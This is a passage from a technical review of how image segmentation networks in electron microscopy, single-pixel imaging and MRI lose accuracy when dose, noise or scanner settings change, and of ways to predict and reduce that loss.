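Low-dose images also have a different kind of noise. The camera blurs the random variation in electron arrivals, but its electronics add finer-grained noise after the blurring. Larsen and colleagues fitted the strength C of the finest noise relative to the coarsest as

C² = N₀ / (N₀ + N)

where N is the number of electrons per pixel and N₀, the contribution of the electronics, is 0.01. For pixels 0.075 Å wide, in the middle of their simulated range, C is 0.09 at 200 electrons per square ångström and 0.29 at 20. Multiplying ordinary electron noise would therefore not accurately simulate a very low dose.

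The cause of failure is less certain in an experiment on frozen cells. In *Training Generalized Segmentation Networks with Real and Synthetic Cryo-ET data*, a network segmented a three-dimensional image reasonably well at a dose of 90 electrons per square ångström, but poorly when the researchers imaged the same spot again at 45. Halving the dose increases the noise relative to the signal by only 41%. The first exposure could have damaged the specimen, although the researchers think this unlikely because the combined dose stayed below 150.

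Retraining can help identify the cause. If a network trained on low-dose images does well at that dose, the images contain enough information and the original network failed because the noise was unfamiliar. In Sytwu and colleagues' study, for instance, adding artificial noise to the training images recovered much of the lost accuracy. If retraining does not help, the signal may be too weak, but the training set may also be too small or its masks unreliable. Summing several images of the same region is another useful check, because it strengthens the signal relative to the noise without requiring another network.

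### Processing before the network

Software often reconstructs or rescales an image before the network receives it, which can make a small disturbance much more harmful. *The Lift Spectrum* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from single-pixel cameras, which have one light detector instead of a grid. Such a camera applies a series of patterns to the scene and records the total light for each. In this study, 512 readings represented an image of 128 by 128 pixels.

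Han and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining a mask. One reconstructs an image from the readings and gives it to a segmentation network trained on such reconstructions. The other uses a network that calculates the mask directly from the readings. They trained both without measurement noise, then added noise to the test readings. At 20 dB, the noise is one tenth as strong as the variation that the scene causes between readings. The table shows the IoU of the objects, averaged over three training runs:

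| Test images | Reconstruction, no noise | Reconstruction, 20 dB | Direct, no noise | Direct, 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| White blood cells | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Without noise, reconstruction gives better masks for all three kinds of image, but at 20 dB it gives worse ones. Someone who tested only on clean data would therefore choose the wrong method for a noisy instrument.

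Unfamiliar input is the most direct cause. The segmentation network had seen only clean reconstructions, and noise covered the test images with speckle. Han and colleagues checked this explanation by retraining the network for digits on noisy reconstructions, either all at 20 dB or at a mixture of noise levels:

| | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise relative to the scene's variation | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% | 32% |
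| Reconstruction, trained without noise | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, trained at 20 dB | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Reconstruction, trained on mixed noise | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Direct, trained without noise | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Retraining at 20 dB brought the score at that level back up from 0.36 to 0.58, so the noisy reconstructions still contained the information needed for the mask. Each retrained version comes from a single training run, but this gain is much larger than the spread between runs in the main experiment.

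Normalisation made the input more unfamiliar. Both methods rescale their input so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1. One of the 512 readings is the total light from the scene, which is much larger than the others. Suppose it is 1,000, the other readings lie between −10 and 10, and noise changes each reading by about 1. Rescaling divides everything by 1,010, so the noise becomes about 0.1% of the range. In a reconstructed image, the total light only adds the same brightness to every pixel, so subtracting the smallest value removes it. If the remaining range were 20, the same noise would be 5% of it.

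Reconstruction also spreads the noise over many pixels, which works in its favour. For M readings, N pixels, and ranges R before rescaling, Han and colleagues estimate how much larger the relative disturbance is in the reconstruction:

ratio = (√M / N) · (R_readings / R_image)

With M = 512 and N = 16,384, the first factor is 0.0014. The second is about 8,900 for digits and 42,000 for cars, so the estimated ratio is about 12 for digits and 58 for cars. Direct measurements over the three datasets gave ratios of 20 to 70.

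These ratios probably explain only part of the difference. Dividing the readings by a large number shrinks the useful variation along with the noise, so the direct network still has to find a weak signal. Its stability may also come from its design and from the coarser masks it produces, which require less detail.

The third cause is that the same error lowers the overlap score more for thin objects. If a mask loses one pixel on every side, a long stroke four pixels wide keeps only half its area and has an IoU of about 0.50, while a square 60 pixels wide still scores 0.93. This helps explain why the digits lost more than the cars, although both networks received noisy reconstructions.

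The average score for digits stays level up to 3% noise, then falls steeply, by about 0.03 per percentage point, until 18%, with no visible jump between the five tested levels. Scores for individual images at 20 dB also suggest a mixture of partial and complete failures. About 24% of the masks had an IoU below 0.25. Even if all of those had scored zero, the others would have averaged only about 0.46, well below the clean score of 0.58, so many of them had lost part of the digit too. On 6% of the images, the network marked almost nothing.

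Most of the failed masks were too thin or fragmented, and few showed a complete but wrong shape. A user may notice such failures by recording the same scene twice and comparing the masks. When Han and colleagues did this with a real single-pixel camera and a projected digit, the two masks from the reconstruction method had an IoU of only 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the direct method. They tested only one object, but the check needs no reference mask and is easy to repeat on other instruments.

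Agreement between masks can be misleading when the network responds too little to its input. SPIFS, an earlier direct method, kept an almost constant score on digits down to 10 dB because it drew nearly the same blob each time. Its masks for different digits had an average IoU of 0.82 with one another, compared with 0.30 for the true masks. A flat degradation curve therefore needs a second check of whether the masks change when the objects do.

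### Why "not robust" and "graceful" can both be right

Sytwu and colleagues concluded that their networks "are not robust across microscope parameters". Rangel DaCosta and Scott, who had also worked on that study, later concluded that networks for the same task fail gracefully. The experiments behind these statements differ in several ways:

| | Sytwu and colleagues | Rangel DaCosta and Scott |
|---|---|---|
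| What varied | Magnification and dose | Defocus and other lens aberrations |
| Images | Real | Simulated |
| Masks | Drawn by hand | Calculated |
| Measure | Dice | Cross-entropy |
| Settings | 4 magnifications, 3 doses | 11 defocus values, and thousands of random combinations of aberrations |

The settings explain much of the apparent conflict. The transfer function describes detail per nanometre, so changing only the pixel size leaves the information overlap σ at 1 and the difference Δε at 0. The optical theory would therefore predict no shift, even though the stripes are twice as wide in pixels as before. The two numbers don't depend on dose either. The later study therefore gives no reason to expect gradual failure when magnification or dose changes.

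Differences in focus may have added to the losses in the real micrographs. The operator focused on the carbon film by eye, so the images were taken close to focus, where a small error in defocus changes the transfer function most. Two sets meant to differ only in magnification could also have differed in defocus by a nanometre or two. Sytwu and colleagues' results do not show how much these differences contributed.

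The measures matter too, because Dice can drop sharply where cross-entropy rises smoothly, even for the same network and images.

"Not robust" also describes how much accuracy a network loses, while "graceful" describes how the loss grows, so both conclusions can be true of a network that loses most of its accuracy gradually. In the magnification experiment, larger changes caused larger losses, which is consistent with a gradual decline. But neighbouring magnifications differed by about 30%, and the lower two doses by a factor of five, so accuracy could have dropped suddenly between the tested values.

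| Case | Settings tested | Shape of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Magnification (Sytwu and colleagues) | 4 | Grows with the change, but too few points to rule out a jump |
| Dose, gold particles (Sytwu and colleagues) | 3 | Unknown |
| Dose, frozen cells (*Training Generalized Segmentation Networks with Real and Synthetic Cryo-ET data*) | 2 | Unknown |
| Dose, one gold particle (Larsen and colleagues) | A rising series | Steep, with most of the U-Net's loss within about a factor of two |
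| Noise, single-pixel camera (Han and colleagues) | 5 levels | Level at first, then a steep decline |

Larsen and colleagues' U-Net comes closest to abrupt failure, but whether a twofold change in dose counts as small depends on how well the microscopist controls the dose. None of the experiments shows accuracy collapsing after a change small enough to come from ordinary variation in the instrument.

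More closely spaced tests would not require much new data. A tester could resize existing micrographs in steps of 2%, covering the range from 0.042 to 0.020 nm per pixel in about 38 steps. This would change feature size without the change in contrast that comes with a different magnification. For dose, a microscopist could record 20 short exposures of the same particles, each at 40 electrons per square ångström, then correct for drift and add them together one by one. This would give a series from 40 to 800 in steps of 40, provided the particles withstand the beam. Each exposure adds its own electronic noise, so a few single exposures at the higher doses are needed to check that the sums are realistic.

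## Predicting the loss without a model of the instrument

Rangel DaCosta and Scott could calculate σ and Δε because they had an equation for how their microscope forms an image. Most users have no such equation for their scanner and its software. They can still try to predict the loss of accuracy from the network's accuracy on familiar images, the difference between old and new images, or the network itself. A good predictor would give the size of the change in accuracy, or at least its direction, since networks sometimes do better on shifted images.

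| Predictor | Needs masks for the new images? | Size of the change | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical bound on the error | Yes | Upper limit only | No |
| Accuracy on familiar images | Yes, for several networks | Yes, if a known straight-line relation holds | Yes, on the same condition |
| Distance between old and new images | No | Moderately at best | No |
| Distance between sets of images with their masks (MID) | No | Rough ranking | Not reliably |
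| Disturbance of another network's features | No | No | No |
| Curvature of the loss | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| Presence of skip connections | No | Weak hint about which design loses more | No |
| Drift towards a constant prediction | No | No | Suggests the kind of error, far from the training data |

### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a two-class classifier can be wrong on new data:

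target error ≤ source error + ½·d + λ

The source error is the share of wrong labels on data like the training data, and the target error is the share on the new data. The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between the source and target data. It is twice the largest difference for any pair of classifiers of the kind under study. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors for the best joint classifier, the one that makes this sum lowest.

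The proof compares the network with the best joint classifier. On the target data, the network can be wrong only where the joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½·d higher on the target data than on the source data, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

Suppose a network mislabels 3% of pixels in familiar images, the largest difference in disagreement is 12 percentage points, and a single classifier could reach an error of 1% on each set. The target error is then at most 3 + 12 + 2 = 17%. The true error could be as high as 17% or could be 3% or less.

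A ceiling of this kind cannot guarantee gradual failure. It may rise smoothly from 5% to 17% as the settings change, while the actual error stays at 3% and then jumps to 15%. It also limits the share of wrong pixels, not the drop in Dice score, so a network can miss a small tumour completely and stay far below the ceiling.

For large networks, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Two networks with different settings of the same 14 million weights may agree on every familiar image and disagree on nearly every pixel of the new ones. ½·d is then almost 1, and an error bound of 100% or more rules nothing out. Calculating λ also requires masks for the new images. If annotators at the two hospitals follow different rules, no classifier can match both, and λ rises even if the scanner has not changed.

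The bound is still useful as a list of what can go wrong. It shows that the error can be high even when the images are similar, if the correct labels differ.

### Accuracy on familiar images

A user with several networks might simply choose the most accurate one and expect it to stay the most accurate under new conditions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found considerable support for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested many networks that label whole images and plotted each network's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. On several collections, including photographs and satellite images, the points lay close to a straight line after a transformation of both axes:

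Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the normal distribution's scale, which enlarges differences between accuracies near 100%. With invented values of a = 1 and b = −0.5, a network that is 90% accurate on familiar images would be 78% accurate on shifted ones, and one at 95% would fall to 87%.

Such a line predicts how much accuracy another network will lose under the same shift. It does not predict the loss under a new shift, because a and b depend on the shift, and estimating them requires several networks and labelled images from the new conditions.

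The relation also fails in cases that matter here. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed that networks that are more accurate on the original data can do worse on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of networks. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed how wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can produce an inverse relation. Hand-drawn masks contain errors, so this could happen in segmentation too.

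In the HRTEM experiments, Rangel DaCosta and Scott found that losses on familiar and shifted images tended to fall together. However, they pooled measurements from all stages of training, and an untrained network does badly on both kinds of images, so part of the correlation reflects how long each network had trained. The correlation is less useful for choosing between two finished networks. For example, Kamann and Rother's two versions of DeepLabv3+ were almost equally accurate on clean images but not on noisy ones.

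### Training a classifier to tell two datasets apart

Another approach, which needs no masks, is to estimate the divergence d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. A tester mixes old and new images and trains a classifier to guess which set each image came from. The classifier's error rate is 0.5 if the sets are alike and close to 0 if they differ clearly. A rough estimate of d is 2·(1 − 2·error), which ranges from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation.

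The classifier's probabilities also give an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If p and q are an image's densities in the first and second sets, KL is the average of log(p/q) over the first set. With equal numbers of images from both sets, an ideal classifier gives each image a probability c = p/(p + q) of coming from the first set, so log(c/(1 − c)) equals log(p/q). KL is zero if c is 0.5 for every image, and log 4 = 1.39 if c is 0.8 for every image in the first set.

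Rangel DaCosta and Scott used a variant of this method to compare their simulated micrographs:

1. Pass each image through the downsampling half of a U-Net with random weights, then average and project the results to make them smaller.
2. Train a small classifier on these numbers to tell the two datasets apart.
3. Take the 256 values in the classifier's second-to-last layer and compress them to eight with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
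4. Estimate KL from the positions of the images in this eight-dimensional space.

The estimates hardly depended on the training settings or the classifier's final performance. But KL was high both when information overlap was low and information content fell, and when overlap was high and information content rose. Networks lost accuracy in the first case and some gained accuracy in the second, so a user could not tell from a high value which to expect.

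The study is inconsistent about whether KL predicts the size of the change in performance. Its main text reports a moderate positive correlation, but its supplement says that KL predicts neither the size of the change nor its direction. The study gives no correlation coefficient to settle this, so a moderate correlation is the most favourable reading.

Such a distance is unlikely to be much more informative, for two general reasons. KL is never negative, so its sign cannot distinguish improvement from decline. A classifier also uses any difference it can find. If a new camera has one dead pixel in a fixed position, the classifier could separate the two sets perfectly, although the pixel would hardly affect a mask.

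### Comparing images together with their masks

A distance that includes the network's masks should relate more directly to the loss of accuracy. Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues proposed one in *MID* (October 2026). It compares a reference collection of images and expert masks with a collection of new images and the network's masks, so the new images need no expert masks.

MID uses MedSigLIP, a network pretrained on medical images, to turn the image and the mask into two lists of numbers. It joins the lists, compresses them to 128 numbers, and describes each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the results. For a reference collection P and a new collection Q,

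MID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½)

If each image had only one number, MID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For means of 0 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2, it would be 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

In the main test, Marcianò and colleagues damaged the expert masks but not the images, for example by shrinking the masks or removing slices. They tested 840 combinations of 56 organ groups, five kinds of damage and three levels of severity. The rank correlation between MID and the Dice score was −0.55, where −1 would mean that MID ranked the combinations perfectly. The correlation was strongest for shrunken masks (−0.65) and weakest for missing slices (−0.42). A version of MID that used only the masks reached −0.47, but the two versions' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the benefit of including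 the images is uncertain.

A smaller test came closer to a change in measurement conditions. It added ghosting, noise or motion to prostate MRI scans and segmented them with a SegResNet. MID rose at each of three severity levels as Dice fell. But MID also depends on the images themselves, so degrading the scans could have raised it even if every mask had stayed correct. MID was 0.050 for livers from the reference collection's own source and 0.154 for healthy livers from another collection, taken with a different scanner and protocol, even though the latter had expert masks. For the pancreas, the corresponding values were 0.038 and 0.238.

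The problem largely disappears when the images are the same for every network. On brain vessel scans, MID put three methods in the same order as their Dice scores:

| Method | MID | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.0035 | 0.83 |
| A2V | 0.0091 | 0.74 |
| SPOCKMIP | 0.026 | 0.65 |

This makes MID more suitable for choosing between networks at a new hospital than for forecasting how much accuracy each will lose there. No formula converts it into a Dice score, and its scale differs about tenfold between organs. MID also needs many samples. In a comparison of CT with MRI, its average value was 1.85 with 10 samples, 0.92 with 25, 0.34 with 250 and 0.30 with 1,000. A laboratory that compared a result from 10 new samples with an earlier one from 1,000 would see a sixfold rise from sample size alone. Comparing results from equal sample sizes avoids this error.

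### Features of a pretrained network

Large pretrained networks, often called foundation models, convert a scan into a list of features useful for many tasks. An artefact that changes these features a lot might also harm segmentation. Mielcarz and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with five such networks. They applied their seven artificial MRI changes to four types of MRI scan from each of 95 patients with brain tumours.

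To measure the disturbance, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X holds the features of one clean scan, and the same row of Y holds those of its altered copy, with each table's average row subtracted. A value of 1 means the scans kept their arrangement relative to one another. For segmentation, the study used TumorSynth, which outlines tumours and healthy brain tissue. It calculated the Dice overlap between TumorSynth's masks for the clean and altered scans.

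The two measures agreed only in part. Ghosting harmed the masks most. It weakens every third line of the scanner's raw data, which adds faint, displaced copies of the head to the image. The overlap fell to 0.79 at the mildest level and 0.69 at the strongest. Noise was the second most harmful, yet two of the five foundation models, 3DINO and NeuroVFM, changed comparatively little under ghosting or noise. Spikes, isolated errors in the raw data that cover the image with stripes, disturbed every model except 3DINO but harmed the masks only moderately. Predictions based on NeuroVFM would therefore have overestimated the harm from spikes relative to ghosting.

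CKA can miss acquisition shifts. Because it subtracts the average, it stays at 1 if a new setting moves the features of every scan by the same amount. A change of scanner might cause such a uniform shift, which could be enough to cause segmentation errors.

The study shows that a user can't take a convenient public model as a stand-in for the network that draws the masks. A segmentation network's own features may still be linked to its accuracy. The study did not test this, because TumorSynth used none of the five models and the Dice scores measured how stable its masks were, not how correct.

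### The curvature of the loss

Rangel DaCosta and Scott also examined how the segmentation networks' loss depends on their weights. Training adjusts a network's weights until small changes no longer reduce the loss much. Around that point, the loss may rise steeply when the weights move in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors are the directions, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each.

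The curvature depends on the images used to calculate the loss. If it is similar for the training images and a set of shifted images, the same combinations of weights matter for both, which could mean that the network uses the same features. To test this, the study trained 48 more U-Nets at defocus values of −15, 0 and +15 nm and calculated their curvature on all eleven defocus datasets after 1, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the training data.

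It then compared the twelve steepest directions for each pair of datasets. If θ₁ to θ₁₂ are the angles between the two sets of directions, the distance between the sets is √(θ₁² + … + θ₁₂²). It is 0 for identical sets and 5.4 for sets at right angles. As training went on, the directions lined up for the datasets on which the networks generalised well, and the overall distributions of steepness became similar too. Networks trained at zero defocus had the best alignment, which fits their good results on other datasets.

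Rangel DaCosta and Scott conclude that curvature could be a good predictor, but they give no coefficient linking it to the loss of accuracy and did not use it to forecast results on unseen data. Calculating the curvature of the loss function also requires the correct masks for the shifted images, and someone who has those can measure the Dice score directly. Curvature would therefore save work only if it could be calculated without the masks.

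### Skip connections

A simpler property of a network is whether it has skip connections. Early layers respond to local brightness and texture, which are the first things a change of instrument alters. Skip connections could therefore pass the disturbance directly to the late layers before the deeper layers can average it out.

*Do we really need that skip-connection?* (Kamath, Willmann and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard U-Net with a version without skip connections and an Attention U-Net, using artificial textures and three collections of medical images. Skip connections helped little when the object's texture differed clearly from the background, and more when the two were similar. On the medical images, the networks with skip connections lost more accuracy under unfamiliar conditions than the one without them.

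Their 2025 extension covered breast ultrasound, colon tissue slides, heart MRI and spleen CT. It sorted the networks into three groups, which *Segmentation Model Robustness to Image Variations*, a summary of Kamath's research, describes as follows:

| Group | Designs | Most robust in |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | Versions of the networks below without them | 7 of 16 tests |
| Enhanced | Attention-gated U-Net, UNet++ | 6 of 16 tests |
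| Standard | U-Net, V-Net | 3 of 16 tests |

These counts are too close to confirm that skip connections trade robustness for performance, as Kamath and colleagues interpret them. A split of 7, 6 and 3 would not be surprising even if all three groups were equally robust. The enhanced designs also keep their skip connections (UNet++ has more than a U-Net), so networks with skip connections won nine of the 16 tests. The counts give some reason to doubt the standard designs but don't show that removing the connections is the best remedy. They also don't show how much accuracy each group lost.

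The training images may matter more than the connections. According to the review *Applications, image analysis, and interpretation of computer vision in medical imaging*, designs differ less in robustness when the training set covers a wider range of textures.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

The predictors so far concern how much accuracy a network loses, whereas Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied what it predicts on very unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they found that predictions on eight datasets often moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best guess one could make from the training labels without seeing the input. With cross-entropy loss, this guess is the frequency of each class.

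In their explanation, each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds fixed numbers, the biases. Unfamiliar inputs match the learned weights poorly and tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers. The biases stay the same, so they increasingly determine the output.

Kang and colleagues studied tasks with one prediction per image, so extending their result to segmentation is an inference. Suppose a tumour covers 5% of the pixels in the training images. As measurement conditions changed, a network trained with cross-entropy would drift towards a tumour probability of 0.05 at every pixel. It would then label every pixel as background, leaving the mask empty. Its confidence would be 95% at each pixel, so the failure would be silent.

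Even if the probabilities drift gradually, the tumour could vanish suddenly from the segmentation if all its pixels fall below the 0.5 threshold together. If they fall below it at different times, the segmented region would shrink or break up first.

A different training set would lead to a different mask. If cells covered 80% of the training micrographs, the network would label everything "cell" and miss every membrane. The Dice score for cells would still be 1.6/1.8 = 0.89, so the failure would show only in the membrane score, which would be zero.

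The training loss matters too. If a network predicts the same probability q at every pixel and the object covers a fraction f of the image, soft Dice is 2qf/(q + f). This increases with q, so a network trained on soft Dice alone would drift towards marking the whole image. For an object covering 5% of the pixels, adding cross-entropy with equal weight lowers the best value of q to about 0.07, and the mask is empty again.

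The experiments in earlier sections fit this picture only partly. A drift towards background would explain why Sytwu and colleagues' networks marked too little at low doses, but not why they marked too much at high ones. The drift also depends on the signals becoming weaker, whereas a rise in brightness or contrast can strengthen them and push the outputs to extremes. The drift is therefore a guess about shifts that destroy familiar patterns, such as heavy noise, and a poor way to predict the effects of small changes in settings.

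### Labelling a small sample instead

Since none of these predictors gives the size of the loss at an untested setting, the standard for comparison is having an expert outline a few of the new images. If the Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 between images, 20 expert outlines are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.07. This is accurate enough to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.75, and it gives the size and direction of the change.

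Predictors that need no masks can help decide where to focus this effort. A laboratory with images from ten scanners could train classifiers to compare each scanner's images with the training set, then start with the scanners whose images differ most. It should also label some images from a scanner whose images seem similar to the training set, because similarity does not prove that the network's masks are still correct.

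## Training for a wider range of settings

A laboratory that finds poor masks at a new setting can change how it prepares its images, which images it trains on, or the training objective. These changes can make accuracy drop more slowly as settings move away from those used in training, or raise accuracy at every setting. Suppose a network has a Dice score of 0.90 on images like its training images (its home score), and the score drops by 0.03 with each step away from them. The network meets a required score of 0.80 for up to three steps. If retraining reduces the drop to 0.01 per step, the limit moves to ten steps. If retraining instead raises every score by 0.05 and the drop per step stays at 0.03, the limit moves to five.

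A higher home score is less useful for a network that fails abruptly. If the score holds at 0.90 and collapses at the fifteenth step, starting from 0.95 does not delay the collapse. The usable range would widen only if training moved the collapse to a later step. A tester needs curves from before and after the change in training to tell whether it raised the home score or delayed the collapse. Most published comparisons cover only a few conditions, often without a natural order, so they can show that the loss of accuracy shrank but not where the network fails.

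### Preparing the images

Preprocessing costs almost nothing. A microscope camera records counts that depend on the dose and the camera's gain, so software has to rescale them before training. Sytwu and colleagues made three versions of a small dataset, eight micrographs of gold particles cut into 211 patches, with a different method of rescaling for each:

- Normalisation sets the smallest value in an image to 0 and the largest to 1.
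- Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.
- Histogram-based scaling normalises the image but ignores the darkest and brightest 1% of pixels.

All three gave high Dice scores on the training images. On other images from the same microscope session, normalisation led to the largest drop and the most variable scores, while standardisation gave the highest and most consistent scores.

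Extreme pixels explain the difference. Suppose the darkest pixel in an image has 500 counts and the brightest has 1,500, and a particle is 100 counts darker than its surroundings. Dividing by the range of 1,000 counts gives the particle a contrast of 0.10. If a single pixel reaches 2,400 counts, the contrast falls to 0.05, although the particle has not changed. The standard deviation hardly changes, because that pixel is one among millions.

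The second step, flat-field correction, removes uneven illumination. Sytwu and colleagues fitted a smooth brightness surface to each micrograph, giving the particles little weight, and divided the micrograph by that surface. Without this step, a patch from a bright corner has a higher average brightness than one from a dark corner, even after the whole micrograph is standardised.

The correction was tested on four sessions with the same kind of particle, magnification and dose. Without it, networks did well on the session they were trained on but failed on the others. The correction greatly improved their results on the other sessions and left their scores on the training session about the same, so it reduced the loss of accuracy between sessions. Because the sessions have no order, the results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as conditions change, or at what point the networks fail.

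Preprocessing could not remove every difference. Sytwu and colleagues applied both standardisation and flat-field correction in their later experiments, but networks still lost accuracy at other magnifications and doses. Standardisation also works best when background fills most of the image. If crystals fill it, their strong stripes change the mean and standard deviation.

### Adding noise to the training images

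Augmentation alters the training images at random and leaves their masks unchanged. To prepare networks for lower electron doses, Sytwu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to micrographs taken at their highest dose, 884 electrons per square ångström. They measured the noise strength, ρ, in standard deviations of the image.

The noise improved scores at all three doses, including the original one. With the best ρ for each dose, the networks matched or beat those trained on real images taken at that dose. Lower doses needed stronger noise, but every network got worse once ρ exceeded 1, probably because the noise then hid the particles.

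A laboratory may not know the best ρ in advance, so Sytwu and colleagues also trained networks with ρ drawn at random between zero and a maximum. These networks did well at the high and middle doses, but at 80 electrons per square ångström they performed worse than networks trained for the low dose. Strong noise may have been too rare in their training images. For example, if the low dose requires a ρ of at least 0.8 and the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only a fifth of the training images have enough noise.

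The successful networks were trained on images that did not closely imitate low-dose images. Matching the 3.3 times higher relative noise of the low dose would take a ρ of about 3 if noise caused all the variation in the high-dose images, or about 1.6 if noise accounted for half of the standard deviation. Both values are in the range where performance declined. Sytwu and colleagues also found that the best ρ reproduced neither the contrast nor the noise texture of the real low-dose images. The added noise may have helped by keeping the networks from relying on accidental details.

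When Sytwu and colleagues added noise to the middle-dose images instead, the networks did well on low-dose images but poorly on high-dose ones.

Three doses are too few to show whether the curve became flatter or the failure moved to more extreme doses. Han and colleagues tested the single-pixel camera at five noise levels, which makes the change clearer. Training on mixed noise kept the reconstruction method's scores fairly level where they had previously collapsed, and barely lowered them at the lowest noise level. The steep part of the curve had therefore moved at least as far as the highest noise level tested.

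### Simulating more varied images

Noise is easy to add to a finished image, but simulating a change of defocus or pulse sequence requires a model of the instrument. Rangel DaCosta and colleagues wrote a program called Construction Zone that builds random atomic structures for simulated micrographs. With it, they could vary one property of the training set at a time and test the trained networks on real micrographs.

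In one experiment, the training set stayed at 1,024 images but covered more values of defocus. On real images of small gold particles, the average score rose only slightly, but scores varied much less between networks trained from different random starting weights. Varying the thickness of the carbon film both raised the scores and made them more consistent. Neither benefit was noticeable on the large gold or cadmium selenide particles, where the simulated structures may have matched the real ones less well.

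Training with a wider range of defocus therefore mainly protected against an unlucky training run, which matters to a laboratory that trains only one network. However, each score covers a whole collection of real micrographs, so the scores do not show whether accuracy fell more slowly as the defocus changed.

More realistic simulation had a larger effect on gold. Rangel DaCosta and colleagues simulated the thermal motion of the atoms, small lens aberrations and the contrast lost when electrons lose energy in the specimen. With 512 training images, these additions raised the best F1 score from 0.71 to 0.82 on large gold particles and from 0.74 to 0.81 on small ones, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.65 on cadmium selenide. Thermal motion requires the most computation, because each image averages eight simulations with slightly displaced atoms.

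In MRI, Borges, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *The role of MRI physics in brain segmentation CNNs*, used signal equations to create new scans during training. They started from maps of proton density PD and of the tissue times T1 and T2* at every voxel, so they did not have to estimate these from an ordinary scan as Posselt and colleagues did. For SPGR, a common sequence for imaging anatomy, the signal is

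s = G · PD · sin θ · (1 − E) / (1 − E·cos θ) · exp(−TE/T2*), with E = exp(−TR/T1)

Here G is the scanner's gain and θ is the flip angle, the angle by which a radio pulse tips the magnetisation. The flip angle controls how strongly T1 differences appear in the image. For example, if two tissues have equal PD and T2* but T1 values of 1,000 and 1,500 ms, then at a TR of 30 ms the first is 41% brighter with a flip angle of 30° but only 6% brighter with one of 5°.

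For MPRAGE, another anatomical sequence, Borges and colleagues used a similar equation and varied the inversion time. They combined three measures:

1. They supplied the scanner settings to the network along with the image.
2. They filled each training batch with differently simulated scans of the same person and penalised differences between the network's final feature maps for them.
3. They drew new settings at random throughout training instead of preparing a fixed set of scans.

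The comparison network was an nnU-Net that was also trained on varied settings, using a fixed set of simulated scans. The table gives Dice scores within and beyond the training range. For MPRAGE, training covered inversion times of 600 to 1,200 ms, and the wider test covered 100 to 2,000 ms.

| Sequence and tissue | nnU-Net, within range | nnU-Net, beyond range | All three measures, within range | All three measures, beyond range |
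|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRAGE, grey matter | 0.966 | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| MPRAGE, white matter | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.962 | 0.960 |
| SPGR, grey matter | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.930 | 0.913 |
| SPGR, white matter | 0.893 | 0.873 | 0.921 | 0.899 |

For MPRAGE, the method almost eliminated the loss of accuracy beyond the training range. For SPGR, it raised the scores, but the loss grew from 0.006 to 0.017 in grey matter and from 0.020 to 0.022 in white matter.

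Measured volumes improved more than Dice. Beyond the training range, the white matter volume of the same person varied by 16% between SPGR settings with the nnU-Net and by 4.5% with the full method. Most of the remaining outliers had flip angles below 10°, where T1 contrast is weak, and training had covered only 15° to 75°. The penalty on differing features brought the largest gain. Supplying the settings alone raised the variation to 26%, perhaps because the network had not been trained on values outside that range.

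All the test scans were simulated too, using data from only five people. The results therefore do not show how well the network segments scans affected by things the equations leave out, such as movement or an uneven magnetic field. The method also requires tissue maps, which few hospitals collect routinely.

### Collecting scans from more instruments

Real scans include effects that equations miss, but experts have to outline the structures in them. In *Impact of MRI sequence heterogeneity on deep learning–based segmentation of brain metastases*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on a varied collection of scans. They trained an Attention U-Net and DUCK-Net 3D, which combines filters that cover areas of several sizes, on contrast-enhanced scans from one Korean hospital. They tested both on 12 scans from each of three sequences, which the hospital labels MPR,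 thick MPR and SPACE. Each table cell gives the Dice score for the Attention U-Net first, then for DUCK-Net.

| Training scans | Number | MPR test | Thick MPR test | SPACE test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences | 889 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
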